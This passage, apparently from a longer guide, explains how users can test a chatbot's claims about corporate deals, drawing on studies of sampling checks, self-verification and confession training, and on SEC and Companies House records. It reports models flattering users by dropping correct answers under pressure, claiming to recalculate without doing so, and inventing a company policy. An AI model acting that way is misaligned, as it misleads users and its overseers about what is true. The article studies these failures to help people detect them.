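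Whether a challenge helps overall depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If a is that share, c the share of wrong answers it corrects and k the share of right answers it abandons, accuracy changes by

(1 − a)c − ak

This is positive when a is below c/(c + k), which is about 76% for the Qwen model with full replies. A model is probably right less often than that about minor investments, so challenging it would help if the same threshold applied. It may not apply, because Lee's models could reason their way to an answer from a list of four that always included the correct one. A model that has invented a board seat has no list to choose from and may have nothing to reason with.

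Giving a model room to work through a problem also doesn't guarantee that it will. In an arithmetic example from *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the correct answer from two options and kept it when the user neutrally asked for a final answer. When the user added that they were "fairly confident this was wrong", the model said it would recalculate, but it showed no calculation and switched to the wrong answer.

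Users who contradict a claim often name an alternative, and in Tran's experiment naming one had the largest effect. When the user simply stated the right answer, Qwen corrected 57 of its 81 errors. When the user stated a plausible wrong answer, Qwen gave up 77 of its 119 right answers. The pattern held across the other models and question sets that Tran retained, where stating the right answer corrected at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing did. The models mostly followed the user's answer, whether or not it was true. We would expect this from models trained to please users, though a model might also reasonably treat a user's answer as information.

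New evidence also corrects errors mainly when it states the right answer. Tran took errors that persisted after the question was repeated once and gave four models a sentence from a document about the topic. Sentences containing the right answer corrected 67% to 76% of the errors, while those without it corrected at most 12%, or 16% when a model rather than matching software judged the replies. Sentences without the answer could also turn up to 70% of right answers into wrong ones.

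This makes it harder to refute an event that never happened. A document can correct the year of a real merger by giving the right one, but companies don't usually publish statements that a particular investor never joined their board. The user can often show only something like an empty search or a dead link. Feld's screenshot was evidence of this kind, whereas the message that ended the dispute stated the answer directly.

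A user who insists on a wrong answer can lead a model to accept it, even when the model has good evidence against it. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave models all the evidence they needed and then added a wrong answer. When a user insisted on that answer, accuracy fell by 32.9 percentage points for Nvidia's Nemotron and 12.6 for OpenAI's gpt-oss. When the wrong answer appeared instead as a confident statement by the assistant, Nemotron's accuracy fell by 16.1 points. Both effects appear to be real, and user pressure lowered Nemotron's accuracy about twice as much as its own apparent commitment to the answer.

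### Why a retraction proves little

A chatbot's retraction, like its assurance, can be weak evidence about whether an event took place. A retraction is strong evidence that the event didn't happen only if the model withdraws false claims much more often than true ones. Suppose half of its claims about small deals are false, and under pressure it withdraws 60% of the false ones and 40% of the true ones. A retraction then raises the probability that the claim was false from 50% to only 60%.

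Some models do abandon about 40% of their true claims when challenged. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, challenged two models' trivia answers with plain doubt, a claim of expertise, an emotional complaint, and a report that everyone else disagreed. The models replaced 42% and 43% of their right answers with wrong ones, and corrected only 13% and 14% of their wrong answers. Plain doubt most easily swayed one model and the emotional complaint the other, so a user can't assume that a calm question is always safer. Both models are tiny by current standards, and larger ones may give up fewer right answers.

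A model can also abandon a correct answer without adopting the user's wrong one. Of the 468 cases that gpt-oss had answered correctly from the evidence, it abandoned its answer in 67 under pressure from the insistent user. It adopted the user's wrong answer in 19 of these and abstained in 34. A model that says "I can't confirm that" may therefore be responding to pressure, even when the evidence in the context supports its original claim.

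Apologies are even less informative. OLMo-2, one of the models Lee tested, began 80% of its replies to the challenge with a concession but abandoned only about 20% of its correct answers. It often told the user they were right and then repeated its original answer.

Training models to stand firm might protect false claims as well as true ones. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes giving up a right answer without new information from correcting a wrong one when evidence arrives, and according to its title, suppressing the first can impair the second. Lee saw a similar trade-off after altering one model's internal activity. When Lee read the model's answers before it could reason, the change stopped it from abandoning any right answers but cut its rate of correcting wrong ones from 13.8% to 1.5%.

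A user can learn more from a retraction by also denying a claim they know is true and seeing whether the model retracts that. Feld really had sat on MakerBot's board. If he had denied this just as firmly in a separate conversation and Gemini had retracted it too, he could have learned almost nothing from its retraction about GrabCAD.

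## Whether a model can detect its own fabrication

A chatbot's assurance that a deal took place is weak evidence, and so is its retraction. Several separate answers to the same question can be more informative than either. When Kalai and colleagues asked a DeepSeek model for Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave three different dates. Each would have looked plausible on its own, but the disagreement between them showed that the model was guessing.

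Sampling checks apply this observation by putting the same question to a model several times, in sessions that share no context, and measuring how far the answers agree. A fact that appeared often in the training text should come out nearly every time, while a guess should vary. The sessions have to be separate because a model that can see its earlier answer tends to repeat it, as Gemma did. The software also has to pick tokens with some randomness, which Tran's software did not do.

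### Asking who wrote a book that does not exist

*Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal et al., 2023) tested whether models can detect references they have invented. The researchers asked six models for five existing works on each of 200 computer science topics, for a total of 1,000 titles per model. They counted a title as invented if a Bing search for the exact words found nothing. By that test, GPT-4 had made up 46.8% of its titles and ChatGPT 59.6%.

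The researchers ran the obvious check by asking the model whether the work exists, in three wordings, ten times each, and used the share of "yes" answers as a score. Their other check came from police interviewing, where detectives question witnesses separately and ask open questions. They asked the model in three separate sessions who wrote the work, then had it estimate how far the lists of authors overlapped. Matching lists are better evidence than repeated "yes" answers, which a model can give without any information about the work, because it is unlikely to name the same three authors each time by luck.

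For GPT-4, the two checks separated real titles from invented ones about equally well. The plainest yes-or-no wording scored 0.89 and the question about authors scored 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The question about authors worked better for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, but neither check worked well for the three weakest models. ChatGPT's assurances to Schwartz don't contradict GPT-4's yes-or-no result, because Schwartz questioned a different model, in a conversation that already contained the invented cases, and got one answer where the researchers collected ten.

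The check on authors failed when GPT-4 invented the title "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and named Hillier and Lieberman as its authors in all three sessions. They wrote a real textbook called *Introduction to Operations Research*, and the invented title was similar enough to produce the same wrong answer every time. The same could happen with the GrabCAD board seat. Lead investors commonly join the board, so a model that relies on this pattern might name the same false director in every session. The check can also reject a real title, because a model may recognize the title without being able to recall who wrote it.

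### From single answers to whole passages

Most claims about companies come in longer replies, where one sentence may be false and the next one true. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, developed a sampling check for this situation. They had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style articles, mostly about people, and labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand. Nearly three quarters of the sentences contained an error. GPT-3 then wrote each article another 20 times. In the most accurate version of the check, ChatGPT compared each original sentence with each new article and judged whether the article supported it. The score is

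score = (new articles that do not support the sentence) / (all new articles)

A sentence that only 2 of the 20 new articles support would score 0.9 and is probably false. The check scored 93 out of 100 at finding false sentences, on a measure where flagging sentences at random scores 73 because 73% of them were false. It scored lower at finding true sentences (67, against 27 for chance) and at finding badly wrong sentences in articles that were not complete inventions (53, against 30). A false board seat in a mostly accurate profile of an investor is closer to this last case.

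The version that needs the least compute finds the word in each sentence that appears least often across the new articles, and it scored 86. A director's name that appears in only one of twenty answers is suspicious for the same reason. *SelfCheck-Eval* refines this by counting words with similar meanings together.

Using twenty new articles instead of four raised the correlation between the scores for whole articles and the human labels only from 0.76 to 0.78. Comparing each sentence with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article raised it to 0.86, which was higher than with any number of new articles the researchers tried.

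Sampling checks also need a rule for when two differently worded answers count as the same. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, had a language model decide this. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the simplest version of their measure is

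semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Semantic entropy is zero when all the answers mean the same thing and rises as they spread over more meanings. With ten answers to each question, it averaged 0.79 at separating wrong answers from right ones, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1, across five sets of questions and six open models. A similar measure that treats every difference in wording as a different answer averaged 0.69.

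Grouping answers requires some judgment. When the researchers asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the model sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The answers were compatible, but the software grouped them separately and wrongly flagged a fabrication. Anyone who checks the date of a merger this way should decide beforehand whether the year is enough.

The scores above come from GPT-3, GPT-4 and open models of the same period, so it is uncertain how well these methods would work on the leading models of 2026. The closest test on newer models is the two-answer safeguard in Kalai and colleagues' Nature paper. It cut errors in four leading models of late 2025, so some of their wrong answers still varied between attempts. However, the safeguard compares only two answers, and the result doesn't show how much comparing five or ten would help.

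### Five answers about one joint venture

A user could run this kind of check by hand, as in the following example with invented companies and answers. A chatbot has stated that the shipping company Corvane formed a $120 million joint venture with Tessaro Energy in March 2021. The user opens five new sessions and asks in each, "Has Corvane ever formed a joint venture to build fuel terminals? If so, who was the partner, in what month did they announce it, and what was it worth?" The question doesn't mention Tessaro or assume that there was a venture.

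| Session | Partner | Month | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tessaro Energy | March 2021 | $120 million |
| 2 | Tessaro Energy | June 2020 | $85 million |
| 3 | Tessaro Energy | September 2021 | $200 million |
| 4 | Ostrel Gas | November 2019 | $120 million |
| 5 | Knows of no venture | – | – |

One way to score the table is to count how many sessions support each part of the original claim, as SelfCheckGPT does. Three of the five sessions support the partner, but only one supports the month. Two mention $120 million, but session 4 gives that figure for a venture with a different partner, so only one supports the value.

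Semantic entropy measures the spread without reference to the original claim. The answers about the partner fall into three groups, with shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2:

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.95

If the abstention counts as its own group, all five answers about the month differ, so the entropy is ln 5, or about 1.61, the maximum for five answers. If the user had asked only for the year, sessions 1 and 3 would have agreed and the entropy would have been 1.33.

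The partner is named more consistently than the month, but it may not be more reliable. Tessaro may keep appearing because it is the obvious company for Corvane to work with, just as Hillier and Lieberman were the obvious authors. Dates and sums of money are more arbitrary, so guesses are less likely to agree on them. In this example they vary between answers, which gives the user good reason to doubt the claim.

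That doesn't prove the venture is fictitious. The table could look the same for a real venture that appeared in only one newspaper report, because the model would have learned too little about it to give a stable answer. The check detects guessing, and a model may guess about real events as well as invented ones. None of the three studies tested company news, so there is no established score above which a user should reject a claim.

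The sessions also have to be independent. If the chatbot carries notes from one conversation to the next, the original claim could be in those notes, so the user would need to turn that feature off. If the chatbot searches the web, all five sessions may find the same page and agree because they relied on that single source.

### Checking a draft without seeing it

Sampling leaves the user to compare the answers. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had the model check its own reply instead. The model drafts a reply, writes questions that would test the facts in the draft, answers them, and uses the answers to revise the draft.

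In one example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. When asked separately where she was born, it correctly answered Chicago, and the revised list didn't include her. As in the snowballing experiment, the model had the right fact but didn't use it in its first reply.

The researchers tried several ways of answering the questions, using Meta's Llama 65B. In the simplest, the model wrote the questions and answers in one go, with the draft still in its context. In another, it answered each question in a separate prompt that left out the draft, so that it could not copy the draft's errors.

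An automated checker found 55.9% of the statements in the original biography drafts correct. Checking with the draft visible raised this to 60.8%, and hiding the draft raised it to 63.7%. Adding a step in which the model compared each answer with the draft and marked contradictions raised it to 71.4%, the largest gain. The final biographies also contained fewer facts, about 12 on average, down from about 17 in the drafts.

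The best version of the method also removed most of the wrong names from lists of people born in a given city, but it removed about a third of the right names too. The average number of wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, and the average number of right names fell from 0.59 to 0.38.

The wording of the check questions also seems to matter. Open questions such as "Where was she born?" did slightly better than yes-or-no questions that stated the claim being checked. In some examples, ChatGPT agreed with the claim in a yes-or-no question whether it was right or wrong. For Feld's supposed board seat, "Who sat on GrabCAD's board in 2011?" would probably be a better check than "Did Brad Feld sit on GrabCAD's board?" Both are better than "Why did Feld join GrabCAD's board?", which brings the invention into the new session even though the draft is hidden. A model that writes its own check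 questions from a false draft could easily include a question that assumes the invention is true.

Dhuliawala and colleagues used no outside sources, so their method can correct an error only if the model can answer the check question correctly. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that without external data the method may confirm a wrong answer. The search-based chatbot Perplexity did better than Llama did with the checks when the facts were very rare, as an obscure minority stake would be.

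### A second review in a fresh session

A user can paste a reply into a new conversation and ask for a review instead of writing check questions. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared this with asking for a review in the original conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work, including code, technical documents and presentation scripts. Five errors were planted in each piece, and the same model then looked for them.

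The results use F1, a score that is high only if both the share of reported problems that were real errors and the share of errors that the review found are high. Reviews in a fresh session averaged 28.6%. When the model reviewed its work a second time in the original session, with its first review visible, it averaged 21.7%. The difference is statistically significant and fits the self-correction blind spot that Tsui measured, since the fresh session presents the text as someone else's.

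However, a single review in the original session averaged 27.1%, and the gap between that and the fresh session could easily be due to chance. The study suggests that a second review works better in a fresh session, but it doesn't show that a fresh session beats a single review in the original one.

The first version of the paper claimed that the fresh session had a significant advantage over all the alternatives, but that result depended on one of the three runs of single self-reviews. While reusing the records, Song found that 92% of the descriptions of errors in that run appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Song could not confirm that the model had produced them and excluded the run.

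Even the remaining result needs some caution. Song worked alone and used one model and only 30 pieces of work. The reviews in the original session were in Korean and those in fresh sessions were in English, which may have affected both the reviews and the scoring. In the third run, the fresh session and the repeated review performed almost equally well.

For someone checking a corporate event, the low scores may matter more than the differences between them. Fresh sessions found 48% of the planted factual errors and single self-reviews found 50%, so either would miss about half. A more relevant example comes from the drafting of the paper itself, which Song wrote with Claude's help. A fresh session reviewed the draft and found 15 errors, but it missed wrong author names in 7 of the 15 references, including invented co-authors in three of them. Another session, which concentrated on the references,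 found these mistakes. A general review may likewise miss an invented director's name, because nothing in the text contradicts it.

### Training a model to confess

OpenAI has tried to make a model report its own failures by rewarding it for doing so. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the work, Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues further trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking. Part of the time, they rewarded its replies in the usual way. The rest of the time, they prompted it for a confession after it replied. The model had to list the instructions and goals its reply should have met, explain how well it had met them, and mention any uncertainties. A separate grading model rewarded the confession for being complete and accurate.

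This could help with the problem that ordinary grading rewards guessing, because the model can also earn something by admitting the guess afterwards.

The summary gives these average results for five tests of hallucination:

| | Confessed (%) | Did not confess (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2 | 2.9 |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0 | 42.2 |

The reported shares imply that the model confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations and falsely confessed after about 21% of its other replies. But the four shares add up to only 95.3%, and the summary doesn't explain the missing 4.7%. If all the missing cases were hallucinations without a confession, the model would have confessed to only about 84% of its hallucinations.

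If the rates of 93% and 21% held for claims about small deals, and half of those claims were false, a confession would raise the probability that a claim was false from 50% to about 82%, compared with 60% for the retraction under pressure in the earlier example. But the tests did not concern corporate events, so the rates may differ for them.

The summary also notes that a model won't confess to behaviour it doesn't know is wrong. This limit may or may not apply to an invented joint venture. If the model's answers about the venture would vary from one session to the next, that is some sign of guessing, which training might teach the model to report. If the model gives the same false answer every time, it may have nothing to confess. The grading model may also have difficulty rewarding an honest confession about a minor deal, because it needs some way to find out whether the deal took place.

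### When the wrong answer never changes

All these checks rely on a model handling facts differently from inventions. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues found many errors without the usual signs of uncertainty. They selected trivia questions that a model answered correctly in every one of several attempts, then asked them again after one of two short, unrelated introductions. One was a user's request for help with a school project, and the other was a story, containing a few spelling mistakes, about two students taking a test. The models now got some of the questions wrong.

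The researchers measured the models' certainty about these wrong answers in three ways, including semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were above the threshold, so a filter based on certainty would have missed them. Of the three filters, the one that measured variety among sampled answers missed the most errors.

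Confident errors also tended to recur on the same questions. Of the trivia questions on which a Mistral model made a confident error after at least one of the two introductions, it made one after both on 28%. For randomly chosen errors, the figure was about 5%. Most people use models trained to follow instructions, and this training seemed to make errors more confident. About a fifth of the basic Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 50%, while about a fifth of the instruction-trained version's errors had a probability of at least 90%.

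These findings don't transfer directly to invented corporate events. Simhi and colleagues studied questions the models could answer correctly, and left out cases where high certainty came from having learned something false. A question about an invented joint venture has no correct answer. The models were also fairly small, with 7 to 27 billion weights. The study still shows that a wrong answer doesn't always look uncertain. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) calls false answers given with unusually high confidence "delusions", and describes them as persisting despite contrary evidence.

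If a model names a certain false partner 20% of the time, the chance that all five sessions of the five-session check name that partner is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If it names the false partner 95% of the time, the chance is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The check would usually expose the first fabrication but make the second look well established. Running more sessions would hardly help with the second, because they would mostly repeat the same mistake.

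Asking several chatbots instead of one may not expose a fabrication. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of public text, so different models may have learned the same associations and make the same guess. Simhi and colleagues compared one model's errors across different prompts, not errors across different models, so their study doesn't show how often different models make the same guess.

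A second model's agreement is stronger evidence when the detail is harder to guess. Suppose the second model would name Tessaro 90% of the time if the venture were real and 60% of the time if it were not, because Tessaro is the obvious partner. Its agreement multiplies the odds that the venture is real by only 1.5. If it would give the same month 90% of the time for a real venture and only 2% of the time by chance for an invented one, agreement on the month multiplies the odds by 45.

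Even models that give the same month for an event can all be wrong if they were trained on the same false or outdated report. Companies sometimes announce a joint venture, with a partner, a date and a value, and later abandon it. Several models could then give the same details for a venture that never began operating, and only an outside record, such as a company filing, could settle whether it did.

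## Checking a claimed corporate event against outside records

A real corporate event usually leaves documents that exist independently of anything a chatbot says. The most useful are primary records, which come from a party to the event or from the authority that registers it. One good primary record can settle whether a deal took place. A failed search means little until the user knows whether the event required a filing, because many real events never appear in public records.

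### What companies have to file

In the United States, companies with publicly traded shares report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and anyone can search their filings for free in its EDGAR database. The most relevant filing is Form 8-K, a short report of a significant event, with a numbered item for each type of event. Companies must file most of these reports within four business days, according to *How to Read an 8-K*, a bulletin by the SEC's Office of Investor Education and Advocacy.

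| Claimed event | Item | When a real event may not appear |
|---|---|---|
| Signing a merger, joint venture or major contract | 1.01 | The agreement is immaterial or part of ordinary business |
| Completing the purchase or sale of a business | 2.01 | The assets are not significant |
| Selling the company's own shares privately | 3.02 | The sale is no more than 1% of that class of shares (5% for smaller companies) |
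| Appointing a director or senior executive | 5.02 | Shareholders elected the director, and the vote is under Item 5.07 |
| Anything else the company thinks important | 8.01 | The company chooses not to report it |

Item 1.03 covers bankruptcy, so an invented bankruptcy of a listed airline, like the one in ChatGPT's fake Miller judgment, would be easy to check today.

The largest gap in company filings is that they can leave out events that aren't material. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to invest, so whether an event qualifies depends partly on the size of the company. A $120 million joint venture could transform a small company but make no visible difference to a much larger partner. If both are listed, the smaller partner's filings are the better place to look.

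A search of 8-Ks will also usually miss deals by the many foreign companies listed in New York that file their annual reports on Form 20-F. O'Reilly's *The Current Report*, a chapter from a manual on SEC reporting, ties the 8-K requirement to companies that file their annual reports on Form 10-K.

Private companies file much less. If a start-up sells shares under Regulation D, a common exemption from registering them with the SEC, it must file a notice called Form D within 15 days of the first sale. The notice becomes public on EDGAR, according to the SEC's guide for small businesses (2026). National Law Review notes that the form identifies executive officers and directors. It doesn't list investors, so it is more useful for checking a claimed board seat than a claimed investment. Companies can also raise money under other exemptions, and a director who joins and leaves between funding rounds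 may never appear on a Form D.

In Britain, even private companies must report new directors to Companies House, whose register is free to search. The United States has no national equivalent, and Delaware, where many start-ups incorporate, doesn't show directors in its free search.

Merger authorities may also have records of large acquisitions. The European Commission publishes its merger decisions in a case register. It approved Nvidia's $700 million purchase of the Israeli software company Run:ai in December 2024, as PYMNTS's *Nvidia's $700 Million Buyout of Run:ai Gets EU Approval, Deal Finalized* reported. American law keeps companies' merger notifications confidential, so a US review may leave no public record unless it ends in court or a settlement.

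A minority stake in a private company, a seat on a start-up's board or a small joint venture can be real yet leave no official record. A model also seems most likely to invent minor events of this kind about well-known names. For many such events, the only primary record a user is likely to find is an announcement by one of the parties.

### The round that Foundry did not lead

Feld knew from memory that he had never sat on GrabCAD's board, but a stranger could have found several of Gemini's errors on the company's blog. GrabCAD's chief executive, Hardi Meybaum (2011), announced the funding round there on 9 June in *1.1 million dollar investment in GrabCAD*. He named three venture capital firms (Matrix Partners, Atlas Venture and NextView Ventures) and four individual investors, and neither Foundry nor Feld is among them.

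Splitting Gemini's account into separate claims shows how much of it was true.

| Gemini's claim | What the records show |
|---|---|
| The round raised $1.1 million | Correct |
| It took place in May 2011 | GrabCAD closed it in the week of 9 June |
| Matrix and Foundry led it | Matrix led it, and GrabCAD's list of investors doesn't include Foundry |
| Feld joined the board with that round | No record found; David Skok of Matrix joined in January 2012 |
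| TechCrunch covered the round | Correct, though probably not on the date Gemini gave |
| Stratasys bought GrabCAD in 2014 | Correct |

GfxSpeak's *GrabCAD lands $1.1 million investment* identifies Matrix as the lead investor. On the day of the announcement, SiliconANGLE's *Skype Engineers Spin Up $1M for Innovative Nordic Startup* (2011) listed the same seven investors. Both probably drew on information from GrabCAD, so they are weaker evidence than two independent reports would be.

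The explanation in Gemini's retraction was that lead investors commonly join the board. GrabCAD did follow this pattern, but with a different investor. Meybaum (2012), in *Taking it to the next level*, announced that Skok, a partner at Matrix, was joining the board as the company raised another $4 million. Gemini's account resembled this real event, which happened about seven months after the date Gemini gave.

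Mings's blog post *GrabCAD Rocks the Funding, Lands $1.1M* also directed readers to an announcement of the round at TechCrunch, so Gemini's TechCrunch citation had a real counterpart. The quoted sentence about Feld therefore looks more like a content failure than a reference failure. The citation's date of 25 May was probably wrong too, because it fell about two weeks before the round closed. A user who checked only whether TechCrunch had covered the round would have found that it had, and might have accepted the rest.

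The board seat is harder to rule out than the investment, because a person can sit on a board without his firm having led a round, and Meybaum's post about Skok doesn't list the other directors. Later coverage makes it unlikely that Foundry invested. The Next Web's *Engineering community GrabCAD lands $8.15M from CRV, Yammer founder David Sacks* reports a further round led by Charles River Ventures, with Matrix, Atlas and NextView investing again. WGBH's *Classic immigration story* (2014) credits four Boston venture firms with the roughly $14 million that GrabCAD raised. The firms named by The Next Web account for all four, and Foundry is in Colorado.

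A Form D would be a more direct test. Companies have had to file the form electronically since 16 March 2009, according to the Federal Register's *Electronic Filing and Revision of Form D* (2008). If GrabCAD used Regulation D in June 2011, its notice should be on EDGAR and list its directors at that time. Feld's absence from that list would count strongly against the claim that he joined in May.

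### Feld's mistake about the buyer

Feld and Gemini also disagreed about who bought GrabCAD. Feld wrote that the buyer was MakerBot, a 3D printer maker on whose board he had sat, while Gemini correctly named Stratasys. Stratasys (2014) announced on 23 September that it had completed the purchase and that GrabCAD would operate as a unit within its products and technology group. MakerBot appears in the same announcement as a Stratasys subsidiary. Feld knew that Stratasys owned MakerBot at the time, so he may have remembered the part of the company he knew best.

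This matters because his word ended the argument with Gemini. He was very reliable about his own board seats but slightly unreliable about another company's purchase.

The announcements also show the limits of press reports. WGBH reported on 19 September that Stratasys had bought GrabCAD that week for $100 million. But on 16 September Stratasys had only signed an agreement to buy the company, and it did not disclose the terms. Stratasys's announcements can confirm the purchase and its completion date, but not the reported price.

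Stratasys files Form 20-F, so it did not have to file an 8-K when it bought GrabCAD. Anyone who found no 8-K and concluded that Gemini had invented the purchase would have been wrong.

### A real purchase that an older model could not know

In late August 2026, news outlets reported that the chipmaker Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, for $12.9 billion. Unlike the GrabCAD seat, this claim was true, but it could not have appeared in the training data of a model with an earlier cutoff.

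The first step is again to look for an announcement by one of the parties. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), wrote in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the company had agreed to pay $12,930,300,000. He posted it on 3 September, shortly before 8 a.m. in New York, and Nvidia filed an 8-K within minutes. secwatch.observer's *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026), an automated summary of the filing, gives the filing's number and links to the original on EDGAR.

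A DeepSeek language model wrote that summary, and the site advises readers to check it against the filing. IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Confirms $13 Billion Deal To Acquire Open-Weight AI Platform Hugging Face* gives the same terms from the filing, about $11.9 billion for the shareholders and up to $1 billion to retain employees. Together, these come to roughly the price in Huang's post. A user who found only the headline figures might think one was an error or that the model had made one up.

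The companies signed on 2 September, so a user might expect the filing under Item 1.01, which covers material agreements. Nvidia used Item 8.01, which covers news that no other item requires a company to report. It may have judged the deal too small to be material, since the price was less than a quarter of the $59.7 billion profit that the Russian trade site Sostav reports for Nvidia's latest quarter. WilmerHale's *Keeping Current with Form 8-K* (2024) also explains that a company using Item 8.01 to meet the SEC's fair disclosure rule must follow that rule's deadline, which can be earlier than four business days.

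If a purchase of almost $13 billion can fall outside Item 1.01, a user can conclude very little from a missing filing about a $120 million joint venture with Nvidia. A search should also cover all items, because someone who looked only at 1.01 would have missed that purchase.

The records support the claim that Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, but not that it has completed the purchase. On 4 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* reported that the purchase was still pending. The US Department of Justice has asked about the deal's effect on competition, according to two unnamed people in NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The department declined to comment, so a user has no official record to confirm the inquiry, even if it is real.

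A model trained before September 2026 and running without search should reply that it doesn't know about the agreement, but it could also deny it and give a plausible reason. Sostav's *Nvidia может купить Hugging Face за $12,9 млрд* ("Nvidia may buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion") mentions news from January 2026 that Hugging Face had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia at a valuation of $7 billion. Hypothetically, a model that had learned of the refusal but not the later agreement might cite the refusal as evidence against the agreement. When a claimed event is later than the model's cutoff, a denial from memory should not change the user's estimate of whether it happened, because the model would have the same information either way.

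IBTimes Australia describes that $500 million as an offer to buy the whole company, which is hard to believe because investors had valued Hugging Face at $4.5 billion in 2023. Human-written articles can also get facts wrong, and a model with search could repeat such an error with a link to a real article.

### Several pages, one source

The August reports about Hugging Face were probably less independent than they looked. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Reportedly Bets $12.9B On Hugging Face* credited The Information, a technology news site. Sostav credited Reuters and did not mention The Information. Reuters was probably relaying The Information's report, in which case there was only one original source, though a reader could easily count two. The report turned out to be right, but before 3 September the number of articles didn't show how well it had been confirmed.

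Company databases can also make an event that never happened look confirmed. Seedtable's *GrabCAD* lists a $14 million funding round in March 2019, more than four years after Stratasys bought the whole company. GetLatka, another database, also lists a $14 million round in 2019 and gives its source as "Not recorded". One database may have copied the other, or both may have taken the entry from a third. GrabCAD had raised $14 million in total by its last round before the sale, so someone may have mistaken that total for a new investment. A chatbot could therefore cite two real pages for a round that almost certainly never happened.

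Some pages in search results are written by language models. LLMpedia's *GrabCAD*, for example, is an encyclopedia entry that GPT-5-mini wrote from memory, and it carries a notice that it may contain fabrications. The entry correctly names Stratasys as GrabCAD's owner, but a user who treats it as outside confirmation of another model's answer has only consulted a second model. A chatbot that draws on the entry may also omit the notice.

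People can also plant false pages deliberately. In February 2026 a BBC journalist published a blog post full of invented facts, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews soon repeated them as true, according to *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog*, an AI-generated summary on the OECD's monitor of AI incidents. A false press release about a joint venture could mislead models in the same way, especially if the companies were obscure and no other page mentioned the venture. The user would then get a false answer even though the model had not invented the deal.

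An invented claim can also spread from a chatbot to the web. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes how a support bot at Cursor, which makes a programming tool, told a customer in April 2025 that each subscription now worked on only one device. The company had no such policy, but users were already discussing it on Reddit and Hacker News when a co-founder, Michael Truell, denied it. A search at that point would have found many people discussing the policy because of one bot's reply, and only the company could settle whether the policy was real.

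### Real links that do not support the claim

A chatbot with web search spares the user some of this work. HalluHard, the test of cited claims, provides the best measurements. Its results on research questions show how each kind of citation failure changes when a model can search.

| Model | Reference failures (%) | Content failures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 28.1 | 73.8 |
| The same, with web search | 6.4 | 51.6 |
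| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 83.9 |
| The same, with web search | 7.0 | 29.5 |

Content failures fell much less than false references did, particularly for GPT-5.2. The two columns overlap because a source that doesn't exist can't support a claim. Subtracting the reference failures from each model's total failure rate leaves the claims that cited a real source incorrectly. With search, these made up 46.2% of GPT-5.2's claims and 22.6% of Claude's. Among claims that cited a real source, the source failed to support about half of GPT-5.2's and about a quarter of Claude's.

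Fan and colleagues point to two likely reasons. The models could not open PDFs from the links they found, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. Claude also cited encyclopedias more often, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers. A model might read press releases and recent SEC filings more reliably because they are ordinary web pages, but documents at Companies House are mostly PDFs. HalluHard's strict marking also raises these figures, and models newer than these two, which date from late 2025, may do better.

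Someone checking a deal has to read the linked page, even when the link works. Feld's links were dead, which at least revealed a problem. A link to the real announcement of GrabCAD's round would have opened normally, and the user would have had to read the list of investors to see that Foundry was missing.

### How much each check is worth

Bayes' rule gives a way to compare these checks. Let p be the probability that the event is real before the check, a the chance of the observed result if the event is real, and b the chance of the same result if it is not. Afterwards, the probability that the event is real is

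pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

A check is informative when a and b are far apart. The table starts from a 30% chance that a claimed deal is real. All the inputs are illustrative, since no study has measured them for corporate events.

| Result of the check | If real (%) | If not real (%) | Probability afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model says "yes" again | 95 | 80 | 34 |
| Answers agree across fresh sessions | 80 | 20 | 63 |
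| No filing found, and the law required none | 90 | 99 | 28 |
| No filing found, though the law required one | 5 | 99 | 2 |
| An announcement on a party's own website | 80 | 0.5 | 99 |

A second "yes" adds little evidence, because the model would probably give it whether or not the event happened. The figure for fresh sessions is too high for minor deals. If answers about real but obscure deals agreed only 40% of the time, agreement would raise the probability that a deal is real to just 46%.

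The two rows about missing filings describe the same search but lead to opposite conclusions because the legal duty to file differs. The 5% allows for mistakes such as searching under the wrong company name. Failing to find a required filing outweighs the model's consistency. If the model's answers had agreed across fresh sessions, this failure would lower the probability from 63% to about 8%.

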